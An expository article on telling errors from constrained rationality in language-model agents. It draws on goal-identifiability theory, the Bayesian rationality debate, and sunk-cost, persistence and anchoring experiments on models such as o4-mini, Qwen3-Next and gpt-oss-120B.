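| Ten searches have failed | Same line | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Ten have failed and the user says that the line is empty | New line | 0, 1 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Three different pairs of reward and planner produce the same choices. In the first, the reward is 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for the alternative, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. No policy could collect more, so the agent is perfectly rational under this explanation. The second pair reverses the sign of the reward and uses a planner that always takes the action with the lowest reward, so the agent makes the worst possible choice every time. In the third, the reward is always zero and the planner makes these choices whatever the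 reward is. That agent has no goal, so its choices can't be right or wrong.

The explanations an evaluator cares about also fit the table. If the agent's goal is a correct answer, it may be giving too little weight to ten failures, which is an error. Or it may be taking into account that its search tool usually misses, in which case searching again may be right.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. One such planner returns the policy whatever the reward. Choices alone therefore cannot rule out any goal. This matters when a helper acts on an inferred goal. Using an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the helper does, there is some reward under which it falls short of the best outcome by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

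### Why the simplest explanation is no better

The first two explanations look contrived, and scientists normally prefer simpler theories to contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. Running a planner on a reward produces the policy, and this step adds very little to the program, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself. The three explanations in the table come close to that minimum because each consists of the policy plus a brief instruction such as "give 1 to whatever the policy does".

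A sensible explanation also has an opposite that is about equally simple. If we reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner reverse it back, the choices don't change and the program barely grows. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish an agent that wants correct answers from one that wants wrong answers and consistently fails to get them.

The sensible explanation is probably longer than the contrived ones. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation in terms of goals and biases has to state how strong the effect is in each case, which a list of purchases doesn't determine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. The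 claim that the sensible explanation is longer is a conjecture, but the result about the contrived explanations is proven for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Someone could design a language that expresses the sensible explanation in a single character, but they would already need to know that explanation.

### Constraints chosen after the fact

An analyst who fixes the goal but can choose the constraints freely has much the same problem. In the formula for resource rationality, let *h*<sub>0</sub> be the procedure that the agent used and *h*<sub>1</sub> a procedure with a better expected result *U*. Then *h*<sub>0</sub> is still at least as good a choice whenever

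$$\text{cost}(h_1) - \text{cost}(h_0) \;\ge\; U(h_1) - U(h_0)$$

If nothing else determines the costs, the analyst can always find some that make the observed choice optimal. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, and the agent keeps searching a line with a 3% chance of success when an untouched line offers 5%. Staying is the best choice if switching costs at least 0.02 more, perhaps because the agent has to plan a new kind of query. An extra cost of 0.03 is plausible and would make staying rational, but 0.01 is also plausible and would make staying an error. The agent's decision to stay is not evidence for either figure unless we already assume that it chose well.

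An analyst has the same freedom when making assumptions about an agent's information. In the earlier example of two agents with different search tools, staying after ten failures was right if the tool was poor and wrong if it was good. The analyst can therefore explain either choice as optimal, by assuming that an agent that stayed believed its tool was poor, or that an agent that left for the untouched line believed its tool was good.

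If the analyst can assume a different cost for each case, almost no choice counts as an error. Having to use the same costs and beliefs in every case limits which choices the analyst can explain as rational, and economists have tests for whether any cost of information could explain a whole set of choices.

Armstrong and Mindermann note that theories of this kind could in principle redefine many biases as the best use of limited computation in some set of environments. They think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and they object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. For a language model, the equivalent mistake is to assume the user's goal is the same as the training objective.

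### The dispute over just-so stories

Psychologists have had a similar argument about people. Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, criticised models that treat perception and reasoning as nearly optimal inference from uncertain evidence. Such a model needs a prior (how probable each hypothesis is before the evidence), a likelihood (how probable the evidence would be under each hypothesis) and a utility function (how much each outcome is worth). Bowers and Davis argue that modellers adjust all three after seeing the data, so almost any behaviour can be modelled as optimal.

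Bowers and Davis give the example of penalty kicks in football. Goalkeepers save the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball is going, but they nearly always jump early. The researchers who studied this proposed that goalkeepers are optimising something other than saves, because they feel worse about conceding a goal after standing still than after diving. Bowers and Davis find this reasonable, but point out that if goalkeepers had waited, the researchers could have called that optimal too, by using a utility function that counts only goals.

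In another example, moving objects often look slower when contrast is low. One model explained this with a prior that most things move slowly, though its developers said they had no direct evidence for that prior. Later experiments found that fast objects can look faster at low contrast. One of the developers and a colleague replied that a prior that rises at high speeds would fit such a result too. Bowers and Davis also cite Jones and Love's (2011) objection that modellers rarely compare rational models with different assumptions, so a quite different set of assumptions might fit just as well or better. *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* criticises this research for how it selects tasks as well as models.

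Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that Bayesian modellers rarely aim to show that people are optimal. Optimal behaviour is undefined until someone specifies the problem, so they regard each model as a hypothesis about which problem people are solving. Experiments can refute a particular model but not the general approach, as with the germ theory of disease. They also argue that rival approaches have just as many adjustable parts, but that those parts are less visible.

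Their best example of a disciplined model is a 2006 experiment by Griffiths and Tenenbaum. Students predicted, for example, how long a man who is now 39 would live. The researchers took the prior from real data on life spans and other quantities, not from the students' answers, and the students' predictions often matched the model's. Bowers and Davis answer that a much cruder model, which based each prediction on two remembered cases, fitted the results equally well, though the Bayesian model did better in a later set of experiments. In their rejoinder, *Is That What Bayesians Believe?* (2012), they say they never claimed that Bayesian models were more flexible than others. They maintain that even a successful model is weak evidence for its particular priors and likelihoods, because another set would quite likely do as well.

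The reply is a good defence of these models as explanations. When a model fails, a researcher can learn something by asking what other problem people might have been solving. The reply helps much less in judging whether a choice was an error, because an evaluator who revises the problem until the choice looks optimal has already decided that it wasn't one. Griffiths and colleagues accept that an argument for optimality needs strong constraints on its assumptions, and both sides agree that new predictions matter.

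### Assumptions that make the question answerable

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that judging another person's rationality requires assumptions that do not come from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, compare them to the labelled examples that a learning program needs when most of its data has no labels. For a language model, four of these assumptions matter most.

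To separate error from constraint, an evaluator most needs a goal fixed in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann had to infer the goal because nobody can look up what a person really wants. Evaluating a search agent is usually easier, because the evaluator is asking whether the choice was good for the user's task and can state that task before the test. This rules out the fitted reward and the negated one as standards for judging the choice, whatever the model itself may be pursuing. Judging whether the choice was best for the training objective requires a separate goal, which must come from how the developers trained the model.

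Once the goal is fixed, we can tell whether the agent departed from the best unconstrained choice. To explain why it did, we also need to know what information it had. Measuring how often the search tool finds an answer that exists isn't enough, because the agent may not know that rate. An experimenter can write such facts into the context, but the model may still doubt them because of something it learned in training.

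Any other constraint must be measured independently of the choice it is supposed to explain. The price of a tool call and the maximum length of the context are easy to find. A claim that the context was too crowded for the model to use its ten failures is harder to check, but a researcher can stop the run at that point and ask the model to list them. The claim gains support if the model can't list them and looks weaker if it lists all ten, although a model might retrieve facts on request that it would not have used otherwise.

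Finally, the explanation should predict behavior in conditions other than those used to construct it. The agent in the earlier example starts with an 80% chance that the answer lies in its current line, and can switch to another line with a 5% chance of success on the first try. If the context says that each search finds the answer 10% of the time when it is there, the agent should leave after fourteen failures. If the context says 30%, it should leave after nine. An agent that leaves after fourteen failures in both cases looks well calibrated in the first, and only the second shows that it ignores the success rate.

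Testing new predictions does not remove the need to fix the goal. An explanation and its mirror image predict the same choices in every condition, so no experiment on choices can separate them.

### When the assumed model is wrong

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) measured how much a right or wrong assumption about a chooser's bias affects inferences about its goals. It simulated all its choosers, because an experimenter can't give a person one particular bias or check what that person truly wants. Each chooser planned with the Bellman equation, a standard formula that values a situation by the best available combination of immediate reward and future value. Changing one part of the equation produced a bias, so giving less weight to the future, for example, made the chooser short-sighted. An observer then used Bayes' rule to infer from the chooser's actions which of several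 possible rewards it had.

An observer that knew the bias could learn more about a chooser's reward when the chooser was biased than when it was perfectly rational. In a set of random environments, this was true of every bias but one, at some strength of the bias and with enough data. A driving simulation shows why. A car that planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whichever of four rewards it had, so the observer learned almost nothing and gave the true reward a probability of about 25%, the same as a blind guess. A car that planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if its reward put enough weight on speed, and merged otherwise. With this car, the probability was about 50% (both figures are geometric averages).

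An observer who wrongly assumed that the chooser was rational apart from random noise could do worse than one who ignored its behaviour altogether. In one example, a short-sighted chooser walked to a nearby reward because another was too far away for it to consider. An observer who assumed that it had considered both would conclude that the nearby reward was worth at least nearly as much as the distant one. In many cases, though, an observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one who assumed noisy rationality.

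The same mistake is easy to make with a search agent. Someone who assumes the agent has taken all ten failures into account will interpret an eleventh search as a sign that it still expects to find something. If the agent has lost track of the failures, that interpretation is wrong, and telling it that this line of search is unpromising may help less than listing what it has tried. Chan and colleagues supplied the correct bias to the observer, so their results don't show that anyone could have discovered it from the choices.

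### What an experimenter can do with a language model

Language models make some of these assumptions much easier to check. An experimenter can save the context just before the eleventh search and rerun the model from there with one line changed, such as the tool's success rate. The model has no memory of the earlier run unless the experimenter includes it in the context. A person who has already answered a question may remember it, so psychologists often have to compare different people or disguise the repetition.

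Running the unchanged context many times also gives an estimate of the probability that the model will stay. A hundred runs can estimate a rate near 70% to within about nine percentage points. With some models, the experimenter can directly read the probability of every possible next token. But if the model reasons in writing before it chooses, the probability of its final answer depends on that reasoning, so the experimenter still has to average over many runs. The probability that a model will write "search again" is also not its estimate of how likely the search is to succeed.

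Reruns and output probabilities give an observer information about the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann already assumed that the observer knew the whole policy, so their theorem still applies. Once the goal is fixed, reruns and output probabilities are useful because they show which facts and limits change the choice.

Examining how an agent makes its choices can provide information that its policy doesn't contain. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and think she will probably win, based on the cards. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think he has the better hand because he seems confident. She would make the same choice under either of these opposite goals. If Alice were a program, we could inspect it to see whether it estimates its chances from the cards and calls when they are high,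 or from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are low.

Reading the program only works if its variables mean what their names suggest. A language model's internal numbers have no names, so researchers must first work out what they represent, and may get this wrong.

Training is another source of evidence from outside the policy. Developers can check what they rewarded and whether the training questions could usually be answered by following the first promising lead. They can also retrain the model with a different reward and see whether it still persists after ten failures. Retraining a large model from scratch is usually too expensive, and outside researchers rarely have the training records, so most of these experiments have to use smaller models or repeat only a late stage of training.

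## Sunk-cost experiments on language models

A sunk-cost experiment on a language model uses a pair of matched contexts: future prospects are the same in both, but only one reports past spending. The experimenter runs the model in both contexts, repeats this for many scenarios and averages the differences. If *Z* is 1 when the model continues and 0 when it doesn't, the effect over *n* scenarios is

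$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{w=1}^{n}\left[Z_w(\text{spent}) - Z_w(\text{not spent})\right]$$

A scenario in which the model would continue regardless of the past adds nothing to this sum, so differences in how attractive the scenarios are cancel out. The average measures the effect of the history. This effect is a sunk-cost effect only if the history changed nothing that should matter to the choice, which is hard to arrange.

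The best-known story test comes from Arkes and Blumer. *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes* (Białek and Biesiada, 2025) reprints two versions of it. In one, an airline has invested $10 million in developing a plane that radar can't detect. The project is 90% complete when a rival starts selling a faster, more economical plane. The question is whether the airline should spend the last 10% of its research funds to finish the project. In the other version, an employee suggests using the last $1 million of the research funds to build such a plane, and the rival's better plane is already on sale.

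Both airlines have about $1 million left to spend, but the first needs to pay for only the last tenth of a plane, while the second needs a whole one. Someone who doubts that a whole plane can be built for $1 million has a good reason to say yes to the first airline and no to the second. Part of any difference between the answers may therefore reflect the work already done.

### Investment stories

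*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) reports four studies of o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, with 6,500 trials in all. The first study adapts a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw. The model plays a financial executive who gives $10 million for research to one of a company's two divisions, learns how that division did over the next five years, and then divides another $20 million between the two. In half of the trials, a predecessor made the first investment instead. Staw's human participants were most likely to persist when they had made the first choice themselves and it had turned out badly, but the model did not show this pattern.

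| Who made the first investment | Result | Average share of the new $20 million for that division |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Bad | $4.65 million |
| A predecessor | Bad | $5.18 million |
| The model | Good | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | Good | $14.19 million |

After a bad result, o4-mini allocated about half a million dollars less to a division it had chosen itself than to one chosen by a predecessor. This is evidence against the idea that personal responsibility made it invest more, although the two roles differed in other ways. When the model made the first choice itself, it also read that its job depended on sound judgement, which may have made it more careful. It made that choice using ten years of financial data, whereas the experimenters picked the predecessor's division at random.

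The study provides less evidence about sunk costs, because every condition had the same prior investment of $10 million. The large gap between good and bad results isn't a bias, since past performance is a reason to expect similar results in the future.

In the second study, the model advised a vice president on how to invest the $20 million. When the vice president wanted to put more money into a failing division, o4-mini supported the plan in none of 500 trials. The results for a successful division are harder to understand, because the model supported reinvesting in it only 5.6% of the time but supported moving the money away from it 85.8% of the time. The paper reports that the model supported escalation (putting more into the original choice) in 26% of cases overall, but this figure also counts the times it approved plans to move the money elsewhere.

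In the third study, two agents exchanged three rounds of messages about a division that had done badly since the first investment. Pairs escalated in 115 of 249 trials (46.2%) when one agent made the decision and the other only advised, and in 249 of 251 (99.2%) when they were peers who had to decide together. Barkett and colleagues conclude that discussion between equals may amplify bias. But both groups had the same sunk costs, so the difference must come from how they reached a decision. Peers who have to agree may adopt whatever one of them proposes first.

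The reported figures are also inconsistent. The paper gives the average share of money going to the consumer division as 0.462 in one group and 0.992 in the other, the same figures as the escalation rates. Those shares would average 0.728 over all 500 trials, but the paper reports an overall share of 0.487. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, so the 99.2% needs checking before anyone relies on it.

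### Personal pressure and stock options

In the fourth study, the model plays a vice president of finance who has championed one division for over two decades. That division is declining while another gains momentum. The vice president is going through a divorce, has a child's college tuition to pay, may lose their job, and holds stock options whose value depends on the declining division. Over 2,000 trials, o4-mini gave the declining division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget, or about $34.5 million.

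Barkett and colleagues compare this allocation with an even split, but an even split isn't neutral when one division is doing better than the other. They didn't test a version of the prompt without the pressures. The nearest comparison is the first study, in which o4-mini gave a failing division only about a quarter of the money. So something in the new prompt probably raised the allocation, but it may not have been past investment.

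The stock options could explain it. As an invented example, suppose that each extra $1 million would add $0.8 million to the value of the declining division or $1.2 million to that of the growing one. Suppose also that the vice president's options pay 2% of any gain in the declining division, and that the rest of their pay rises by 1% of any gain to the company. They would then earn $24,000 from each million put into the declining division and $12,000 from each million put into the growing one. The company would gain more from investing in the growing division, but the vice president would earn more from investing in the declining one, even if they had just joined the company.

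This explanation assumes that more money can still raise the declining division's value. Another possible cause is the prompt's instruction to weigh the decision as a leader confronting sunk costs, which may have encouraged the model to act out the bias. The vice president in the prompt also has a reputation to protect, which can be a reason to persist, as McAfee and colleagues pointed out.

Four versions of the prompt would separate the effect of the stock options from that of the vice president's history. The vice president would either have championed the declining division or be new to the company, and would hold options in either the declining division or the growing one. If the allocation changes with the options, the model is responding to the character's financial interests. If it changes with the history while the options stay the same, something about the character's past affects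 the decision. The experimenters would still have to rule out concern for reputation before calling this a sunk-cost effect.

The 2,000 trials also provide less information than a reader might expect from so many, because they all repeat one prompt. At least half of the answers were either 64.61% or 83.60%, since the lower quartile and median allocations were both 64.61% and the upper quartile and maximum were both 83.60%. More repetitions can make the average for this prompt more precise, but they can't show what the model would do in another story.

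### When the answer stays the same

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found essentially no sunk-cost effect in the choices of gpt-oss-120B. But counting choices can miss an effect, because a model's preference can shift without changing its answer. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) could measure such a shift in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* because they tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing a reply. Its answer is the option with the highest probability.

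The experiment used an investment story from Arkes and Blumer and an edited version of it, each with and without earlier spending. It also reversed the order of the options "Yes" and "No", and collected 2,000 answers between 30 September and 5 October 2026. Jev rejected the investment every time, but in both stories earlier spending raised the average probability of investing.

| Story | No earlier spending | Earlier spending, "No" listed first | Earlier spending, "Yes" listed first |
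|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00% | 7.12% | 5.92% |
| Edited | 0.00% | 9.16% | 9.39% |

With two options, the answer changes only when the probability of investing passes 50%, so a test that counted answers would have missed the shift. The shift could still affect a program that uses the probabilities. If the program sent a manager every proposal with more than a 5% probability of investing, it would send these proposals only when they mentioned earlier spending.

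The stories may also make the right answer too obvious for the effect to show. In the original story, earlier spending multiplied the odds of investing by six to eight. If it did the same in a closer decision, where the probability of investing was 40% without earlier spending, that probability would rise above 80% and the answer would change. Nobody has shown that the effect works this way, but the possibility is a reason to test close decisions as well as clear ones.

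The shift may not be an error. If the earlier spending in these stories paid for progress, as it did in the airline story, continuing may be a little more attractive. Jev's developer, TypeSafe, trained it to give probabilities that match how often things turn out to be true, so they may also reflect that people often finish projects for good reasons. To count the shift as an error, we would need a story that states the remaining costs and benefits and keeps them the same regardless of earlier spending.

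Imperatrice and colleagues used only two stories, so they can't say how general the effect is. Their results on another classic bias give reason for caution, because Jev answered the original problem correctly all 500 times and an edited version wrongly all 500 times. The earlier findings they cite on sunk costs also conflict. He and Liu (2025) found that language models had little sensitivity to sunk costs, while Chen and colleagues (2026) found effects whose strength and direction varied with the model and the conditions.

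### Whether the stories measure one thing

These disagreements would be unsurprising if different sunk-cost stories measured different things, as they seem to in people. Białek and Biesiada gave 198 people seven stories based on Arkes and Blumer's. They calculated omega, which estimates how much of the variation in people's total scores comes from something the stories have in common. Researchers usually want omega to be at least 0.7, but it was 0.57. With a more varied set of twelve stories and another 197 people, it didn't exceed 0.2.

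In one story, you have paid $100 for a ski trip to Michigan and $50 for one to Wisconsin that you expect to enjoy more. The trips fall on the same weekend, and you can't get a refund for either. People who chose the Michigan trip were no more likely than others to choose to finish the radar-proof plane in another story (the correlation was −0.02). Białek and Biesiada suggest that people honour sunk costs for different reasons in different stories. Some may hate to accept a loss, some may want to seem reliable to others, and some may think that earlier investment makes success more likely, which isn't a bias if it is true.

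Some of the stories are poor tests of sunk costs. In one, you have booked a hotel and planned some sightseeing around a concert in a distant city, and then the singer falls ill. You may still go because you expect to enjoy the rest of the trip. The airline story with the employee's suggestion, as printed, mentions no earlier spending on the plane. Yet of the seven stories, it was the one whose answers correlated most strongly with people's scores on the other six. Answers to the airline stories may therefore be related because they depend on a person's opinion about building inferior planes.

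Low omega shows only that the people who honour sunk costs in one story are not reliably the same people who do so in another. Each story could still have a large average effect. For language models, a result from the airline story, whether positive or null, is weak evidence about other decisions until someone shows that results correlate across stories. Researchers could check this by giving the same set of matched stories to many models.

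Białek and Biesiada recommend replacing hypothetical stories with tasks in which people actually invest time or effort, and cite the waiting experiments on mice, rats and humans as an example. With a language model, an experimenter can write the earlier work into the context, which also avoids the selection problem in those experiments.

### Ten searches down a dead end

Xiao and Yu did this in their test of search agents. A program generated 200 fictional worlds, each a small collection of very short documents with invented names, so that no model could answer from memory. One question asks which organization the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. Four documents lead to the answer. The curator came from the Halcyon Observatory delegation, whose leader and curator was Dagny Hollman. She left in 1951 to start an organization in Harrowgate, which the last document identifies as Cobalt Laboratories.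 Another chain of documents, which doesn't lead to the answer, runs from the organizing committee through Ilsa Kalvane to a company called Meridian Analytics.

In the dead-end condition, the agent's context already contains ten searches along the committee chain, with the results the search tool would have returned. The agent then receives a message with instructions to continue where it left off and answer the question. It has twelve live calls, not counting the ten prefilled searches, and can use each one to search or open a document. Xiao and Yu record a switch if at least one live search returns mostly documents from the correct chain.

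A long context might make any agent search less well, whatever the context says. To allow for this, Xiao and Yu also gave each agent a neutral history in the same world. It had ten searches with three results each and was within 5% of the length of the dead-end history, but it mentioned neither candidate answer and no document from either chain. If *p*<sub>0</sub>, *p*<sub>N</sub> and *p*<sub>D</sub> are the shares of runs with a switch after no history, the neutral history and the dead-end history, then

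$$p_0 - p_D = (p_0 - p_N) + (p_N - p_D)$$

The first bracket is the effect of a full context, and the second is the effect of filling it with dead-end work instead of neutral work. The equation is true by arithmetic, so its usefulness depends on how good a control the neutral history is.

| Model | No history | Neutral history | Dead-end history | Drop from neutral, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
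| Qwen3-Next | 100% | 87% | 23.5% | 63.5 |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 100% | 82.6% | 17.4 |
| Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 85.0% | 15.0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 92.0% | 8.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 7.5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 93.3% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 95.0% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 100% | 96.4% | 3.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Qwen3-Next's total drop of 76.5 points consists of 13 points from the full context and 63.5 from the dead end. The effect is much smaller in the other models, but Xiao and Yu detected it in all of them except MiniMax M2.5. GPT-5.6 Luna's drop comes from seven of 197 worlds, in which it switched after the neutral history but not after the dead end. It never did the reverse. Pairing makes this result much more convincing than a difference of seven runs between two unrelated groups would be.

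Xiao and Yu also tried shorter dead ends of two and five searches. Qwen3-Next's switching had already fallen sharply after two. If the drop depended on the amount of past effort, we might expect two searches to have only a mild effect. The early drop fits a tendency to continue whatever line of search is under way at least as well as it fits a sunk-cost effect.

Xiao and Yu also tested whether agents switch less often when the dead-end searches are their own. The agent read a summary of the searches, described either as its own work or as notes from a previous assistant. They detected no difference in any model. The largest estimate was for Qwen3-Next, which switched 8 points *less* often when the work was described as someone else's, but this could be chance. Like the responsibility comparison in the investment study, this result gives no sign that models defend their own past choices in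 particular.

However, the test was unlikely to detect an ownership effect in some models. For Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated difference is exactly zero, with a 95% confidence interval of ±1.9 points. With 200 pairs, Xiao and Yu's method gives that interval when both conditions have rates of 100% or both have rates of zero. These models probably switched every time they read a summary, so there was no persistence for ownership to increase.

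### What the neutral history leaves open

The two histories contain the same number of searches, so the drop from neutral to dead end can't be due to total effort. It could be due to effort spent on this line, which would be a sunk-cost effect. But the histories also contain different information, and some of it gives the agent a reason to behave differently.

The dead-end history can lead the agent to Meridian Analytics, a plausible wrong answer, while the neutral history mentions no candidate. An agent that thinks it has found the answer may stop searching. This is a mistake about the evidence rather than persistence, but Xiao and Yu's measure counts it as a failure to switch, just as it would if the agent had persisted with the committee chain for all twelve calls.

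Another of their tests suggests that this distinction matters. The agent started without a prefilled history, and the search tool steered its first five searches towards the dead end before working normally. Qwen3-Next switched in only 12% of runs, mostly because it rarely searched again after the steering ended. It made a sixth search in 25 of 200 runs and switched in 24 of those, though these runs may not be typical. In the rest, it either answered before a sixth search or used up its calls by opening documents. Opus 5 made a sixth search in 199 runs and failed to switch in 29 of them. Persistence therefore seems a more likely explanation for Opus 5, although this test had no neutral condition for comparison.

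The dead-end history can also help the agent. In the Norwick example, the second result of the first prefilled search is titled "Halcyon Observatory delegation to the Norwick Trials". It appears to be a document on the correct chain, and the agent could open it at once. A model that used this clue should switch more often after the dead end than after the neutral history. The information in the dead-end history could therefore make switching either more or less likely, and we can't tell which effect is larger.

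The instruction to continue "from where you left off" could have contributed to the difference even if it followed both histories, as the matched design implies, because its meaning depends on the history. After ten searches about the committee, it could easily mean "keep following the committee", whereas ten unrelated searches leave no line to follow. An agent that stayed on the committee chain may therefore have been doing what it thought the user wanted. The summaries in the ownership test asked the agent only to continue its investigation, and Opus 5 apparently always switched after those. The wording might be the reason, but the summaries also left out most of the search results, so this is only a hint. Running the main test again with "Answer the question, using any approach you like" would show whether the instruction mattered.

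Xiao and Yu didn't compute an optimal search policy, and describe their results as behavioural signatures. The earlier example of an agent with a poor search tool gives a rough guide to what is defensible. That agent should abandon its line after fourteen failures, so with ten already in its history it would make four more searches and have eight calls left for something else. Live calls in this experiment carried no penalty up to the limit of twelve, but an agent would still need unusual beliefs to justify using all of them on the committee chain. Where Qwen3-Next did that, it was probably making an error. Where it stopped early with a wrong answer, we would need to know whether the evidence it had seen justified its confidence.

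A stricter test would give the agent the same ten pages of search results in both conditions and vary only how it was told they were obtained. In one condition, the agent would be told that it had used ten paid calls to get them, and in the other, that they came free with the question. In both, it would have twelve calls left, and the request for an answer would be worded the same way. Because the evidence would be identical, a difference in switching would be much closer to a true sunk-cost effect. The difference might still be reasonable if the agent took the decision to use paid calls as a sign that the line of search was promising.

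### Persistence measured against an optimum

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison that has a computed optimum. It uses a game from an earlier study of people, in which the player tries to fill a fishing net with crabs, octopuses or fish. On each turn, the player can accept an offer of some number of one animal. Taking more of the animal already in the net adds to it, but switching to a different animal empties the net first. A full net earns a point. The numbers offered drift up and down, with occasional sudden jumps.

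Suppose a net holds 20 animals and you have 12 crabs. If you expect to catch two crabs per turn, you need four more turns to fill it. If the octopus catch suddenly rises to ten per turn, you should throw the crabs away, because you can fill the net with octopuses in two turns. At only five octopuses per turn, the two choices would take equally long.

The original researchers calculated how much a player would gain by abandoning the current animal, using a program that searches through possible future moves. The indifference point is the gain at which a player is equally likely to stay or leave. It is zero for an optimal player and positive for one who persists too long. Molinaro and colleagues ran each language model 40 times and compared it with the people in the original study.

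| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled | Took the best alternative after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

People stayed too long, and GPT-5 stayed even longer. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments to imitate people, left too early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 isn't in the table because it changed animals just once in each of 10 runs and never in the other 30, which was too seldom to calculate an indifference point. These are 2025 models, so the exact values matter less than what the measure can and can't show.

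The score depended only partly on persistence. Qwen3 32B had a slightly lower indifference point than people but filled four or five fewer nets, partly because it chose worse replacements. Gemini 2.5 Pro resembled people on all three measures, though its training data may have included the published data from the original experiment.

Because the optimum takes the contents of the net into account, a player with a positive indifference point persists more than the work already done can justify. The indifference point is therefore better evidence of a departure from the norm than the switching rates in the search experiment. However, the optimum does not account for the model's constraints. It comes from a program that looks ahead through many possible moves, whereas a model answering briefly may have to rely on a simpler rule. The indifference point also does not show why a player stays. A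 player could overestimate how soon a good offer will disappear, fail to compare the offers at all, or repeat its last choice out of habit.

Habit probably explains why Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated its choices in the main experiment by Molinaro and colleagues, in which players chose which potion to make and tried to guess its recipe. A failed attempt left nothing in the flask to protect, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same potion as on the previous turn 93% of the time, though it guessed correctly on only 7% of turns. It rarely tried recipes in a systematic order, which suggests it wasn't repeating its choice to work through the possible recipes. GPT-5 repeated its choice just as often, but it was right 87% of the time, so it was mostly repeating something that worked.

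The fishing game could test sunk costs directly if researchers varied the number of turns already spent while keeping the player's current position the same. Two players could each have 12 crabs in the net, the same current offers and the same number of turns left, but one would have collected the crabs in three turns and the other in nine. Their most recent offers would also have to match, because a player can use them to predict the next ones. If the player that had spent nine turns were still less willing to leave, neither the crabs in the net nor the expected offers would explain the difference.

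## Testing whether a cue carried information

Many cues can sway a choice, such as past spending, a number mentioned in a question, other people's answers and the wording of an option. Any of these may be irrelevant, or may be evidence about something the chooser doesn't know. An experimenter can test which by changing how much the model could learn from the cue. If the model follows a cue because of the information in it, the model should follow it less when the cue is unreliable or when the model already knows the answer.

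For numbers, Bayes' rule gives the right amount of influence. Suppose a model has its own estimate *m* of some quantity and then reads another figure *a*. If the errors in the two are independent and follow bell curves with variances *s*<sup>2</sup> and *v*, the best combined estimate is

$$\hat{x} = (1-w)\,m + w\,a, \qquad w = \frac{s^2}{s^2+v}$$

If the model's own estimate and the new figure are both typically off by 10, the weight *w* on the new figure should be 0.5. If the model's estimate is typically off by only 2 and the new figure still by 10, *w* should be 0.04. If the model has almost no information and the figure comes from a well-informed person, *w* should be close to 1. If the figure is random, like the last digits of a social security number, *w* should be zero however little information the model has. A model that shifts its estimate toward any number in its prompt would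 give the figure about the same weight in all four cases.

### Anchors on known and unknown quantities

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, the independent researcher Joy Bose ran part of this test. His benchmark, PsyAgentBench, adapts classic psychology experiments for language models. Each experiment has a textbook version and a version with the same structure but invented content, such as made-up commodities in place of general-knowledge quantities. The prompt either names the experiment or presents it as a routine task. Some prompts also include a one-sentence persona that describes the model as either agreeable or sceptical. The table shows the results for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with no persona.

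| Effect | Unnamed, textbook | Unnamed, invented | Named, textbook | Named, invented | People, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring index | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| Sunk cost, in points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| Conformity | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 39.2% | 37% |
| Framing, in points | 2.0 | 1.9 | 61.9 | 78.7 | 50 |

The anchoring index is 0 if a number in the question has no effect on the estimate and 1 if the estimate changes by as much as the number does. The number had no effect on gpt-oss-120B's estimates of known facts, but its estimates of invented quantities were roughly equal to the number. If a test counted any movement toward the anchor as bias, the model would show no bias on the known facts and close to the maximum on the invented quantities.

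Both results fit the formula. A model that knows the answer should give the anchor no weight. Bose points out that for an invented quantity, the anchor is the only information in the prompt, so relying on it may be rational.

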